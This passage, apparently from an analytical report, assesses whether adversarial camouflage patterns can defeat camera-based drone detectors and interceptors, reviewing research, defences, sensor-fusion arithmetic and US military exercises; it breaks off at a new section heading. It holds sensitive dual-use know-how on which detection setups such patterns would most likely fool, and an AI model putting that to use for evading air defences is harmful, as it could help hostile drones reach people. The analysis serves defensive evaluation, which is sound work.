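The clearest outdoor success comes from drones that carry the camera. Many consumer drones can follow a person. Tracking software keeps a box around the person, and the drone moves to keep that box the same size. If the box shrinks, the control software treats the person as moving away and brings the drone closer.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) exploited this with a printed object that the person carries. The tracker's box shrank onto part of the print, and the drone approached. The researchers call this a closed-loop effect because each wrong box changes the drone's position and therefore the next image it records.

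In tests on trackers that the researchers could inspect fully, someone carried the drone by hand for safety instead of flying it, and moved it forward until the box regained its original size. The strongest designs brought it within half a metre every time. The paper also reports that every tracker came within 9 m in every trial, but this is less impressive because the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 m, so some were already within 9 m.

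The researchers tested three commercial models in ten real flights each, without access to the software. One model, which started 12 m away, came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never hit anything. The other two, ultralight drones that normally follow at about 2 m, crashed in six and eight of their ten flights. Only one of the printed designs worked on the commercial drones. With ten flights, an observed rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

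For interceptor drones, the most important part of this result is that a printed surface misled unfamiliar commercial software outdoors, during flight. This supports the third premise in a way the studies of cars do not, and it weakens the argument that flight control, changing views and secret software will together make such patterns harmless.

However, an interception would be very different. The target was a person at close range who could turn a broad printed surface towards the camera. A hostile drone carrying a pattern must fly its route, and the interceptor may approach from any side. The tracking software was also built to follow people at a steady distance, whereas an interceptor's software detects aircraft and steers towards them.

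The error might do little to protect a hostile drone. *FlyTrap* kept the tracker's confidence high and drew the pursuer closer, but an interceptor is already trying to get close. Even when the box shrinks onto one part of the drone, it is still on the drone. An interceptor that judges distance from the size of the box could mistime its approach, but the experiment did not test this. A drone would usually escape only if the tracker lost it or followed something else for long enough.

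### Conspicuous to people and to pattern-finders

A pattern that hides an object from one piece of software may reveal it to another. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) added ten existing patterns to satellite images and trained a detector to find the patterns themselves. The detector scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

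Van Etten then made 24 new patterns and used software to add them to cars, vans, trucks and buses in images taken from drones. On the same scale, the vehicle detector averaged 0.55 on unaltered vehicles and 0.38 on patterned ones. The pattern-finder averaged 0.68, so the patterns were about 24% more detectable than the unaltered vehicles. Larger and more opaque patterns lowered the vehicle detector's score more, but they were generally easier to find.

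Two of the 24 patterns were exceptions. They looked unlike the ten patterns used to train the pattern-finder, which scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. One of the two was the most effective of all against the vehicle detector. A pattern-finder can thus fail on unfamiliar patterns, as a drone detector fails on unfamiliar drones. Van Etten did not test whether people noticed any of the patterns.

In two papers from 2026, researchers claimed that their camouflage deceives people as well as software. In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern for vehicles meant to look natural in its surroundings. In simulated street scenes, it reduced one YOLO detector's average precision from 56% to 22%. Twenty volunteers rated its naturalness at 6.0, compared with 2.4 to 4.8 for four patterns designed mainly to mislead software.

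The volunteers rated how natural the vehicle looked, not whether they noticed it. A bus in an ordinary colour looks natural but is easy to see. The real-world test, on a toy truck, also had mixed results. With the camouflage, one detector's score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, but the YOLO detector's score rose from 0.74 to 0.84, meaning the truck became easier for YOLO to detect.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (*VFACamou*, 2026) printed a pattern on clothing and filmed the wearer from a drone. They claim in the abstract that the method reduces detection by humans, but they report no test in which people searched for the wearer. Their evidence is a measure of colour similarity, which rose from 64% to 75% when they optimised for a natural appearance.

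Van Etten's result concerns software trained to find patterns, while the newer claims concern human impressions, so both can be true. Van Etten's evidence is stronger, though for a narrower claim, because Van Etten measured detection directly. The 2026 papers make it plausible that a less garish pattern can still mislead some detectors, but neither shows that people overlook the object.

In *FlyTrap*'s survey of 200 participants, only 5.9% picked out the printed object as suspicious. But that was an everyday object carried by a pedestrian, and a drone approaching a military base is suspicious however it is painted. Someone who checks a zoomed-in picture will probably recognise a patterned drone as a drone, and may look harder because of the pattern. If the system acts without a person checking the picture, a garish pattern has no drawback for the attacker unless the defender also runs software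 to detect such patterns.

### Small drones, large drones and unknown detectors

The third premise remains unproven for drones. It is least plausible for a small quadcopter hundreds of metres away, because the camera averages its surface into a few pixels.

The effect could more plausibly survive on a large attack drone close to an interceptor. Through a 90-degree lens, a Geran 25 m away is about 96 pixels wide, enough to show a bold pattern. An interceptor chasing from behind and closing at 10 m per second would take two and a half seconds to reach it. SCOUT keeps a track without a detection for only half a second. Distance alone therefore doesn't rule out a pattern breaking the track before the interceptor arrives, but nobody has shown that one would.

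The evidence that the effect transfers to unknown software is even weaker. The physical tests on cars and models used detectors that the pattern's makers could inspect. In *FlyTrap*, one of several designs misled software that its makers could not inspect, but the target was a person and the software made a different kind of error.

### The missing flight test

None of these experiments tested a patterned drone in flight against a camera-based drone detector. A useful flight test would need the same model of drone in at least four finishes: its normal surface, a plain repaint, a random pattern and an optimised pattern. The random pattern should match the optimised one in size and overall brightness, so that any difference in detection between the two comes from the optimisation.

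The drones would have to fly the same routes at several distances, against both sky and buildings, and in different light. Ordinary and thermal cameras should record each flight at the same time. The researchers would then run the recordings through the detector used to design the pattern and through detectors the pattern's makers never had access to, which are needed to test whether the effect transfers.

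For each finish, the results should include recall and false alarms at several thresholds, the longest gap in detection, and whether tracking continued through it. Interceptors need to be tested in live pursuit, with a safe way to break off, because a wrong bounding box changes the interceptor's course and so its camera's next view, which a recording can't reproduce. These tests should count how often the interceptor reaches its target. A separate group of people should search the same recorded videos without knowing which finish they will see.

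The number of flights needed depends on the size of the effect. Frames from one pass share the same light, route and background, so they are not independent tests. If recall fell from 0.96 to 0.33, as it did on one detector in Turin, about ten passes with each finish would probably be enough to show it. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% reliably, researchers would need about 200 passes with each finish under each set of conditions. Testing four finishes at three distances would therefore take 2,400 passes in one kind of weather.

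## Making image detectors harder to mislead

The fourth premise is that better detectors and other sensors do not restore what the defence has lost. Many methods harden detectors against patterns, and some do well in tests, but those tests used cars, people or everyday objects. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of such a method on drones. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, analysed the field's datasets and found gaps in adversarial robustness. Quaranta proposed using the Turin patterns to train more robust detectors, but did not try it.

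### Training on altered targets

In adversarial training, engineers add correctly labelled images of altered objects to the training set. The detector then learns to rely less on features that the alteration disrupts and more on features that it leaves intact, such as an outline.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, which was partly funded by an EU defence project, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of adversarial training. They used photographs of everyday objects, and their attacks changed pixels across the whole image instead of placing a pattern on one object. The table shows the average precision of one YOLO detector after different kinds of training.

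| Training | Unaltered images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 75.8% | 22.0% | 6.6% |
| On the weaker attack | 75.4% | 70.1% | 36.9% |
| On the stronger attack | 73.5% | 73.6% | 69.1% |

Training on the stronger attack protected the detector against both attacks, while training on the weaker one left it vulnerable to the stronger. Performance on unaltered images fell by only 2.3 points here. Training on a third, heavily distorted set of images lowered it by 7.1 points and still left average precision at 49.4% under the stronger attack. A drone detector would perform worse on ordinary images every day, even if it never encountered a patterned drone.

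These gains are probably overstated. Winter and colleagues appear to have computed their test attacks against the original detector, so the retrained one was never tested on attacks designed for it.

Training a detector against patterns on objects adds a lot of computation, because the pattern has to be recomputed as the detector changes. *PBCAT* (2025) describes the computation needed to extend earlier methods of this kind to detectors as prohibitive, and proposes a less demanding way to choose where on the object to place the training patterns. The closest work on drone detection concerns weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* examines the trade-off between training on foggy images and performance under a clear sky.

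### ARMOR

*ARMOR*, which researchers in Atlanta and Abu Dhabi published in August 2026, avoids the compute-heavy calculation by training on random patches instead of optimised ones. It protects detectors that look for cars from above, and it assumes that the defender has only a few hundred labelled images of the site.

The training has three phases. The detector first learns from ordinary images of the site. The software then blacks out everything outside the hand-drawn boxes and puts a patch of random pixels on each car, so the detector has to recognise a partly covered car without using the road as a clue. This phase alone produces a detector that raises many false alarms, because it has learned that anything not black is a car. The last phase therefore mixes the original backgrounds back in.

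The main test used 780 training images and 63 test images from a fixed camera above a side street. It measured the detector's average confidence score for cars and compared it with the score from the same detector after ordinary training on the same street.

| Car | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Pattern by an attacker unaware of the defence | 0.36 | 0.73 |
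| Pattern by an attacker who knows the defence | 0.14 | 0.62 |

The unaware attacker had a publicly available version of the detector and the same training images, but did not know how the defender had retrained it. The aware attacker had the finished detector. When the researchers varied the aware attacker's method in five ways, the average score ranged from 0.48 to 0.66.

The average score of 0.62 was above the usual threshold of 0.50, but scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If they followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the cars would still fall below the threshold, and about half would with the most effective attack.

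The defence also worked against printed patterns. With a pattern stuck to the roof of a real car, the defended detector's average score was 0.75, against 0.38 for a detector with ordinary training and 0.01 for one that had not been trained on images of the street. The attacker who made these patterns did not know about the defence.

ARMOR performed worse than ordinary training under motion blur. On small toy cars moving past the camera with no pattern on them, its average score was 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary training. The researchers suspect that a detector forced to rely on the car itself is affected more when the car looks different. That would matter for an interceptor drone, where motion blur is common.

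It is hard to predict how much of ARMOR's gain would carry over to drones. Blacking out the background produced most of the gain in the defence-aware test, raising the score from 0.25 to 0.59. A clear sky is already almost empty, so there is less for that step to remove. It might help more with drones in front of trees or buildings, where detectors do worst.

### Finding and removing suspicious regions

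Other defences clean the image before it reaches the detector and leave the detector unchanged. In 2024, Pathak and colleagues treated an adversarial pattern as an obstruction and trained a small network to redraw whatever the pattern covered. They trained it on vehicles partly covered with ordinary textures, so training required no adversarial patterns. Averaged over seven detectors, the method reduced the share of vehicles that a pattern hid from 84% to 59% and added about 4% to processing time.

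That still left more than half of the vehicles hidden. Optimising the patterns explained little of much of the original loss, since plain grey patches of the same size hid 53%. Pathak and colleagues warn that patterns unlike the training textures would probably escape the defence. They tested it with patterns designed against detectors without the defence, so the 59% does not account for an attacker who adapts.

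*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV, systematically compared 11 existing defences of this kind, using 94 patterns and 11 detectors. The targets were people. The table gives average precision over all the detectors for three of the defences. The figures for unaltered images come from the paper's supplement.

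| Defence | How it finds a pattern | With patterns | Unaltered images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | 92.7% | |
| SAC | A network trained to outline patterns | 60.9% | 92.7% | 44 ms |
| NutNet | A network that can redraw only normal image regions | 76.5% | 89.4% | 71 ms |
| PAD | A search for regions that do not fit their surroundings | 76.1% | 91.4% | About 30 s |

Some defences recovered most of the loss. But a camera recording 25 images a second leaves only 40 milliseconds to process each one. Even SAC would fall slightly behind on the hardware used, and PAD is useful only for studying recordings.

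Natural-looking patterns were harder to find, and SAC made practically no difference against two of them. Those two were also much weaker attacks. Without any defence, average precision stayed above 70% against them, compared with 34% to 44% against three more garish patterns.

Defences that remove adversarial patterns fail worst when they remove the target too. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patterns from 3 to 9 m away, PAD did worse than many defences it had beaten in digital tests, because it tended to misidentify people as patterns and erase them.

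Drones would probably make this problem worse. A patch on a person or a car covers only part of the object, so the detector can recognise the rest, but camouflage over a drone's whole surface leaves nothing else to recognise. Removing it would leave a blank silhouette at best. A search for odd regions would also pick out a small textured object against an even sky. A counter-drone system may do better to report such a region than to erase it.

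Two of the 11 defences are certified, meaning there is a mathematical proof that no pattern within set limits can defeat them. One hides different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on each version, so that at least one version hides a small patch completely. The guarantee requires limits on the size and number of patches. Camouflage over the whole drone would fall outside any useful limit, because hiding the pattern would also hide the drone.

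### Combining different detectors

If a pattern exploits the quirks of one detector, a second detector with different quirks may still find the drone. The Turin experiment gives some idea of the benefit. A pattern optimised against YOLOv5 left recall at 0.33 on that detector, 0.51 on YOLOv8 and 0.61 on YOLOv10. Suppose the system raises an alarm when any one of the three finds a drone. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same drone with a probability of:

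0.67 × 0.49 × 0.39 = 0.13

Recall would then be 0.87. If instead the better detectors missed only drones that the worse ones also missed, recall would be 0.61, and the two extra detectors would add nothing to YOLOv10. The thesis does not report how much the misses overlapped. Detectors from one family trained on the same images probably miss many of the same drones.

Running three detectors also takes about three times as much computing as running one, and the system raises a false alarm whenever any of them does. Requiring all three to agree would reduce false alarms, but recall could then not exceed 0.33, and the pattern would need to mislead only one detector to prevent a detection.

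Detectors that differ more should share fewer weaknesses. Winter and colleagues found that their strongest attack, computed on a YOLO detector, cut the average precision of the DINO detector by only 27%, while several others lost more than 80%. DINO uses a transformer, a network that compares distant parts of an image instead of only sliding small filters across it. Winter and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer-based detectors.

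The results support a narrower conclusion, that detector diversity helps until the attacker has a similar detector to develop the attack on. Two other detectors that contain transformers lost 86% and 90% under the same attack. DINO was the most accurate detector in the test and had a larger backbone, so its size or training may explain its resistance as well as its type does. Its loss also rose to 40% when the attack was developed on a detector with a smaller version of DINO's backbone.

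In *Performance optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for robust drone detection*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) combine a standard detector with one built to find camouflaged objects, so that drones are easier to detect against visually complex backgrounds. This addresses ordinary blending, and whether it would also help against a pattern computed to mislead the detector is an open question.

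### Judging by many frames

A pattern has to hide the drone for as long as it is in view, because detecting it in a single frame may be enough to start a track. Suppose a detector finds a patterned drone in 33% of frames. If detections were independent between frames, the probability of missing the drone in 24 consecutive frames, about half a second for SCOUT, would be 0.67²⁴, or less than one in 10,000.

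Successive frames are not independent tests, though, because a pattern that hides the drone in one will probably hide it in the next. If those 24 frames gave only two independent views, the probability of missing the drone in all of them would be 0.67², or 45%. Watching for longer helps mainly because the drone turns or comes closer.

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) presents a defense for self-driving cars that compares the detections in the current frame with those in an earlier one. If objects have suddenly vanished, the software treats this as a possible sign of an adversarial pattern and runs a second, slower stage to counter it. Otherwise, it skips that stage to save computation.

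This method looks for detections that vanish, so it suits a road where a pattern comes into view and hides cars the software had already found. A patterned drone carries its pattern with it, and if the detector misses the drone from the first frame, there is no vanished detection to flag. The method could still help if the pattern starts to work only once the drone is close enough for the camera to resolve the pattern.

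A drone's motion is harder to disguise with paint than its appearance. Software could subtract successive frames to trace a moving object's path, and a second program could then analyze its speed and manner of flight, which might help distinguish drones from birds.

### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the detection threshold is free to implement and lets the detector catch drones whose scores the pattern has reduced, provided those scores are still above the new threshold. It also causes more false alarms.

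If a camera system classifies 10,000 moving objects a day, nearly all of them birds, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 10 false alarms. If lowering the detection threshold raises the rate to 1%, the system produces 100, or about one every 14 minutes. At two minutes per check, an operator would then spend more than three hours a day on false alarms instead of 20 minutes. If the system also detects one real drone that day, the lower threshold reduces the share of alarms that are real from 1 in 11 to 1 in 101. Operators who see so many false alarms are likely to check less carefully.

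How many false alarms a lower threshold causes depends on what else is in view. In the ARMOR test, the detector with ordinary training gave cars an average score of 0.14 when they carried the pattern designed against it, but its average precision was still 0.95 out of 1. Average precision covers all thresholds, so the cars must still have scored above nearly everything else in the picture. A much lower threshold would have found most of them with few false alarms. ARMOR's average precision was 0.97, so its large advantage at a threshold of 0.50 almost disappears if the defender can change the threshold.

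That result, however, came from a fixed camera on a familiar street, where nothing but cars looked much like a car. A camera watching the sky films many birds that the detector scores only slightly below a drone. A defender can limit false alarms by lowering the detection threshold only for objects that radar has already flagged.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who has a copy of the defended system can take the defence into account when calculating a pattern. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an adaptive attack. Testing a defence only on older patterns shows only how well it works against attackers who don't know about it.

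In the ARMOR study, the other defences had average scores of 0.31 to 0.48 against the unaware attacker, but only 0.14 to 0.30 against the aware one. Even that comparison was lenient to several defences that add a step around the detector, because the researchers reused the pattern designed against the underlying detector without adapting it to the extra step.

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass most of the person-detection defences. SAC was easy to defeat, whereas PAD held up fairly well. PAD's result needs some caution because one of its components prevented the researchers from calculating how each change to the pattern would affect the outcome, so they had to attack it indirectly. This is like hiding which pixels have positive weights in the earlier toy detector. The weights are still there, and an attacker may find another way to learn their signs.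 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that defences of this kind give a false sense of security.

The relevant figure depends on who might get hold of the software. An enemy can capture an interceptor, so its designers should plan for an attacker who knows the defence. A camera system at an airport is harder to obtain, so the results for an unaware attacker are probably a better guide to the threat from a hobbyist or a small criminal group.

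### Retraining and the race with the paint shop

A defence trained on example patterns may fail on a new pattern that lacks the features those examples share. Zheng and colleagues tested this by retraining three defences on a large new collection of patterns, then trying them on two kinds of pattern excluded from it. All three improved, but by very different amounts. On one of the excluded kinds, average precision rose from 4% to 71% with the SAC defence, but only from 18% to 22% with Adyolo.

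Retraining on a narrower collection could make a defence worse. When NAPGuard, a third defence, was retrained on an older set of about 1,000 images, its average precision on the same unfamiliar pattern fell from 52% to 44%. A defender who hurries to retrain on the few patterned drones seen so far could see a similar drop. Random patches, as in ARMOR, partly avoid this problem because they don't represent any particular attacker's style.

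Nobody seems to have measured whether defenders can update software faster than an adversary can repaint a fleet. The usual argument that none of this matters much assumes that defenders can. It has some merit, because a new detector can reach every connected camera within hours, and ARMOR needed only 780 labelled images from one street. However, the Ukrainian claim to be adapting faster came without figures, and the tests on people show that retraining can work, but not how quickly an army can do it.

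Distributing a detector update takes less time than preparing it. The defender first has to learn that the detector is missing drones. A missed drone triggers no alarm, so the evidence has to come from another sensor, a wreck or the damage. Someone then has to collect and label images, retrain the detector and check that it still finds drones without camouflage. An attacker whose drones fly only once can change the camouflage on new drones without having to repaint old ones.

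Frequent updates also carry a risk. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* warns that an attacker can tamper with the training data during an update and degrade the whole system. Checking the new images takes time, but skipping the check to stay ahead of new camouflage could do more damage than the camouflage itself.

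## Whether radar, radio and sound sensors make up for a misled camera

A printed pattern leaves a drone's radar echo, radio signals and propeller noise practically unchanged, so a defence with other sensors can still find a drone that its camera software misses. How much this helps depends on how the defence combines the outputs of its sensors into one judgement, which is called sensor fusion.

### Either sensor or both

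Suppose a site has a radar and a camera that each detect 90% of drones, and that their misses are independent, so a drone that escapes the radar is no more likely than any other to escape the camera. If either sensor can raise the alarm alone, the system misses only the drones that both sensors miss, which is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If both sensors must agree, the system detects 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of drones.

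Now suppose camouflage cuts the share of drones the camera finds to 40%. The system still finds 1 − (0.1 × 0.6) = 94% of drones with the either-sensor rule, but only 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% with the both-sensors rule.

The either-sensor rule costs more in false alarms. Suppose 1,000 birds pass the site each day, and the radar mistakes 5% of them for drones and the camera 2%. If these errors are independent too, the rules compare as follows:

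| Rule | Plain drones found | Camouflaged drones found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | 99% | 94% | 69 |
| Both sensors | 81% | 36% | 1 |

The pattern does little harm under the either-sensor rule, raising the number of missed drones from one in 100 to six, while it defeats the other rule. But at two minutes per check, the either-sensor rule's false alarms would take an operator more than two hours a day.

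Real systems offer both rules as settings. A 2021 vendor article carried by ABN Newswire describes one mode that raises the alarm if any type of sensor triggers and another that waits for several sensors to confirm a detection. More expensive systems allow settings in between.

One possible compromise is to require that two out of three sensors detect the drone. If the third sensor is a radio receiver that also detects 90% of drones, this rule detects 97% of plain drones and 88% of camouflaged ones. But a fibre-optic drone sends no radio signal, so the radar and the camera would both have to detect it, and the detection rates fall back to 81% and 36%.

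### When a missing detection counts against the radar

Fusion software can also combine probabilities instead of yes-or-no alarms. This is usually better, but it can give wrong results if the software relies on an outdated figure for how often the camera misses drones.

Suppose the radar data alone give a 50% chance that an object is a drone and not a bird. The camera then looks at it and its software finds no drone. If the camera normally finds 90% of drones and wrongly flags 2% of birds, the chance that the object is a drone falls to:

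(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 9%

If every drone carried the camouflage and the camera found only 40% of them, the correct figure would be 38%. Software calibrated on plain drones would still calculate 9%, and might drop an object that the radar alone would have kept under observation. A poorly calibrated fusion system can therefore do worse than its radar alone.

### Confirmation before firing

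Many sites turn the camera towards a drone only after another sensor has detected it, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Drone Detection* calls "slew-to-cue". A site that responds only after the camera software has confirmed the drone is using the both-sensors rule.

In the example, the radar finds 90 of 100 camouflaged drones and the camera software confirms 36. The other 54 stay on the radar as unconfirmed tracks. The radar also flags 50 birds a day, and the software correctly rejects 49 of them. A camouflaged drone that the software misses is therefore one unconfirmed track among dozens of bird tracks.

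How the system handles a detection that the camera software fails to confirm matters more than the camouflage pattern. An operator who checks a clear enough picture will probably recognise the drone. But if the system automatically closes unconfirmed tracks, the drone gets through even though the radar detected it.

Defenders have good reasons to demand confirmation. Defence IQ's *Protecting civilian infrastructure from drones challenges and solutions* says they must consider what happens if they engage the wrong target. Military orders can also make identification a condition for firing. According to the US National Academies, "weapons tight" allows crews to fire only at small drones they recognise as hostile, while "weapons free" allows them to fire at any small drone they have not positively recognised as friendly. A failed identification is therefore much more likely to prevent a shot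 under weapons tight.

Confirmation that an object is a drone can also come from radar. A drone's spinning rotors cause small frequency changes in its radar echo, called a micro-Doppler signature, which can help distinguish it from a bird. If the system accepts this signature as confirmation, it can respond even if the camera misses the drone.

The range at which this works is uncertain. *Why Detecting Small Drones Is Harder Than It Seems* (Parker, 2026) cites experiments in which radars tracked a very small drone at 3 km and a DJI Phantom 4, a consumer quadcopter, at up to 5 km. The vendor's 2021 article, however, said that most radars could not detect small drones more than 1 or 2 km away. Recognising the rotors generally takes a stronger echo than detecting the drone, so it works at shorter range.

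### The last seconds of an interception

Other sensors help least when an interceptor drone is about to hit its target. If a ground radar measures direction to within half a degree, its position estimate at 5 km can be off by up to about 44 m, while a Geran's wingspan is 2.5 m. Microphones are no better for aiming, because sound takes about three seconds to travel 1 km, and a drone flying at 100 km/h moves about 80 m in that time.

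An interceptor can extrapolate the target's path when its camera briefly loses the target. If the target begins to accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², the extrapolated position is wrong by 0.6 m after half a second, 2.5 m after one second and 10 m after two. A pattern that hides the target for half a second may make no difference, while one that hides it for two seconds could cause a miss. Extrapolation works better against a Geran on a straight course than against a small drone that a pilot is steering.

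If the attempt fails, the crew can still see on the ground radar where the drone is, and launch again if there is time. But a second interceptor with the same software may well fail for the same reason. An interceptor with its own radar, like the one Fortem sells, has a better backup for its camera.

### Failures that several sensors share

The calculations so far assume that sensors fail independently. The camouflage pattern fits that assumption because it affects only the camera, but many ordinary causes of failure can affect more than one sensor at once.

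Several sensors can fail together when a drone flies low between buildings. The buildings block or clutter the radar's view, the background makes the drone harder for camera software to detect, and traffic noise masks the sound of its propellers. Fog weakens both ordinary and thermal cameras, so a site that relies on those two has less backup than it appears to have. Radar works much better in fog than either type of camera.

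Parker reports that a review by Johnson, Moore and Porter covered 33 studies of five sensor technologies and found that none was reliable in all degraded conditions. This is a good argument for using several kinds of sensor, but using several doesn't guarantee that at least one will work at any given moment.

Suppose the radar and the camera each find 97% of drones in easy conditions but only 62% in hard ones, and that one drone in five arrives in hard conditions. Each sensor still finds 90% on average, but the either-sensor rule now finds 97% instead of 99%, so three times as many drones go undetected. In hard conditions alone, the rule misses 14%.

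Camouflage lowers the combined detection rate far more when other sensors are already failing. The next table adds the radio receiver and uses the either-sensor rule, again with invented figures. Each sensor detects 90% of drones unless the table gives a different figure, and camouflage again cuts the camera's detection rate to 40%.

| Situation | Plain drones found | Camouflaged drones found |
|---|---|---|
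| Radar, radio receiver and camera all work | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Fibre-optic drone, so no radio signal | 99% | 94% |
| Fibre-optic drone flying low, so the radar finds only 50% | 95% | 70% |

The same pattern causes a drop of half a percentage point in the top row and 25 points in the bottom row. Testing camouflage against a complete system in good conditions could therefore make it look harmless, while testing it against the camera alone would exaggerate the danger to most sites.

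An attacker can also try to weaken two kinds of sensor at once, as the dark paint and radar-absorbing material on the black Gerans may have done.

### What tests of combined sensors have measured

Field tests confirm that one type of sensor can compensate for another's weaknesses. In *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025), researchers tracked a drone with a radar near one corner of a field and radio receivers spread around the field. The radar became less accurate beyond about 800 m, and trees would often have blocked its view of part of the route. The receivers performed best on the part of the route where the radar performed worst. However, they updated the drone's position only every 3.88 seconds and produced more very large errors, which the radar helped to correct.

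That test measured how accurately the system located a drone, not how often it missed one. The drone was also transmitting radio signals. If it had been controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead, the receivers would have had no signal to detect, and the system would have had to rely on radar alone where the radar was weakest.

Multiplying each sensor's published score does not show how much fusion helps. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes radio, sound and image detectors and software to combine them. The radio detector missed 13 of 1,776 recorded segments with a drone (0.7%) and gave false alarms on 14 of 384 segments without one (3.6%). But the paper reports no accuracy for the combined system, because the recordings came from three separate public collections, made at different times and places, and the three sensors had never observed the same drone together.

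Even the sensors' separate scores can be misleading. The project's sound detector was right 98.1% of the time, but a very simple program using four statistics from each recording was right 93.3% of the time. Much of the task was therefore telling the collections apart, because the recordings without drones came from unrelated collections.

Machine-learning detectors that use sensors other than cameras can also fail. In December 2025, *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* reported that a specially designed radio transmission made several learned radio detectors miss most of a drone's signals. The researchers tested this only in an office, with idle drones a few metres from the receiver.

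This weakens the case for relying on a radio detector as a backup. But an attacker would still need separate methods to fool the camera and the radio detector, because a surface pattern doesn't affect a radio receiver and a radio transmission doesn't affect a camera. Both methods would also have to work at the same time.

### The exercise at Eglin and the Pentagon guide

In October 2025, the US military tested its counter-drone equipment in an exercise called Operation Clear Horizon at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The organiser was Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's lead organisation for countering drones. (Defense One's *The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida* (2026) dates the exercise to September, but the task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said in mid-November that it had taken place the month before.)

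Special forces soldiers played the attackers and flew drones of several sizes. Some drones used ordinary radio links, others harder-to-jam links or fibre-optic cables. Operators in Colorado also controlled drones in Florida over the mobile phone network. This variety makes the exercise more useful than a demonstration against a single drone model.

*JIATF 401 documents nearly two-dozen validated cUAS requirements, capability gaps, more* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the exercise revealed critical gaps in detecting and defeating small drones. For example, defenders needed a way to combine reports from scattered radars and other systems, and to pass a track from one base to the next. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander* (2025), Ross explained that users of different command systems had previously had to integrate each new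 component separately. He wanted common communication standards so that sensors would connect as easily as devices on a home Wi-Fi network.

The either-sensor rule works only if the radar's report reaches the person or program that decides. A base with both a radar and a camera loses the benefit if nobody has connected them. In April 2026, Ross told Defense One that the US armed services now had a single software system for tracking drones.

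The public accounts of the exercise give no detection rates for individual or combined sensors and mention no drones with deceptive patterns. The exercise is good evidence that connecting sensors was a practical problem, but we can't tell from it how many camouflaged drones a connected system would find.

The task force drew on the exercise in its guide *Small Drones, Big Problems*, published in July 2026. Many existing radars were built for large aircraft or fast missiles, and no single detection method is sufficient, according to the summary in Forecast International's *The Pentagon's New C-UAS Handbook* (2026). The guide recommends overlapping sensors and several ways of stopping a drone. Ukraine has successfully tracked fibre-optic drones with combined sensors, which supports that advice.

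Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the guide also covers failures shared across sensors, and that it calls for defenders to model the landscape, the radio spectrum and the communications network together as three kinds of terrain. Hills, buildings, plants and weather distort radar and infrared readings, while heavy radio traffic can hide a drone's signal. The guide's example is Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, where unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days in December 2023. According to the guide, detection failures usually come from unmodelled interactions of this kind, not from defective equipment.

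The guide recommends software for sorting and comparing sensor data but cautions that AI "does not decide what matters", as quoted in Military Times' *Inside the Pentagon’s new handbook on countering drones* (2026). On that approach, a person should investigate when the radar reports a drone and the camera software does not. That would be a sensible protection against adversarial camouflage, though the guide is an introduction for non-specialists and offers no test results.

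### The heat of a jet engine

Surface paint would do very little to hide Russia's newer jet-powered Geran drones. Serzh Marko, a veteran Ukrainian drone operator, said in *Massive thermal footprint leaves Russian turbojet drones exposed to IR interceptors* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) that the hot exhaust nozzle makes them visible to infrared seekers and thermal cameras from extreme distances. Marko expects Ukraine to build jet-powered interceptors that home in on the nozzle.

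This is one operator's statement, without a measured range, but the physics supports it. A jet nozzle is far hotter than the sky or the ground, so the drone is unlikely to blend into a thermal image by accident, as small electric drones sometimes do. A pattern on the wings doesn't change the exhaust temperature. The heat signal should be strongest from behind and weaker from the front, where the airframe hides the nozzle. Cloud or fog can still block it.

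A visible drone can still be hard to catch. The jet-powered Geran-4 cruises at 320 to 380 km/h, or roughly 100 m a second, and an interceptor chasing it has to fly faster. In October 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukrainian aviation was intercepting 55% to 60% of the jet-powered drones. He credited the improvement largely to more ammunition for F-16 fighters, so the figure is weak evidence of how well infrared guidance works.

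### Where the fourth premise holds

The fourth premise, that better detectors and other sensors do not make up for the lost detections, is mostly false for a fixed site with a working radar. If the radar can raise the alarm on its own and someone checks the tracks that the camera software rejects, the site should miss few drones because of a camouflage pattern. Hardened image detectors may catch some of those it still misses, although researchers have tested them only on objects other than drones.

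The premise is more plausible where a response requires the camera software to confirm the detection and no person reviews the detections it rejects. Fixing this is more a matter of changing the procedure than of adding a sensor, and the change leads to more false alarms.

Adversarial camouflage could most plausibly mislead an automated interceptor that carries only an ordinary camera, or a passive system on a vehicle with a single type of sensor. Adding a thermal camera would probably help both, since a printed pattern barely appears in thermal images. The thermal camera would help most against a jet-powered Geran and least against a small electric drone in front of a warm building.

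## Human control, the laws of war and civil rules

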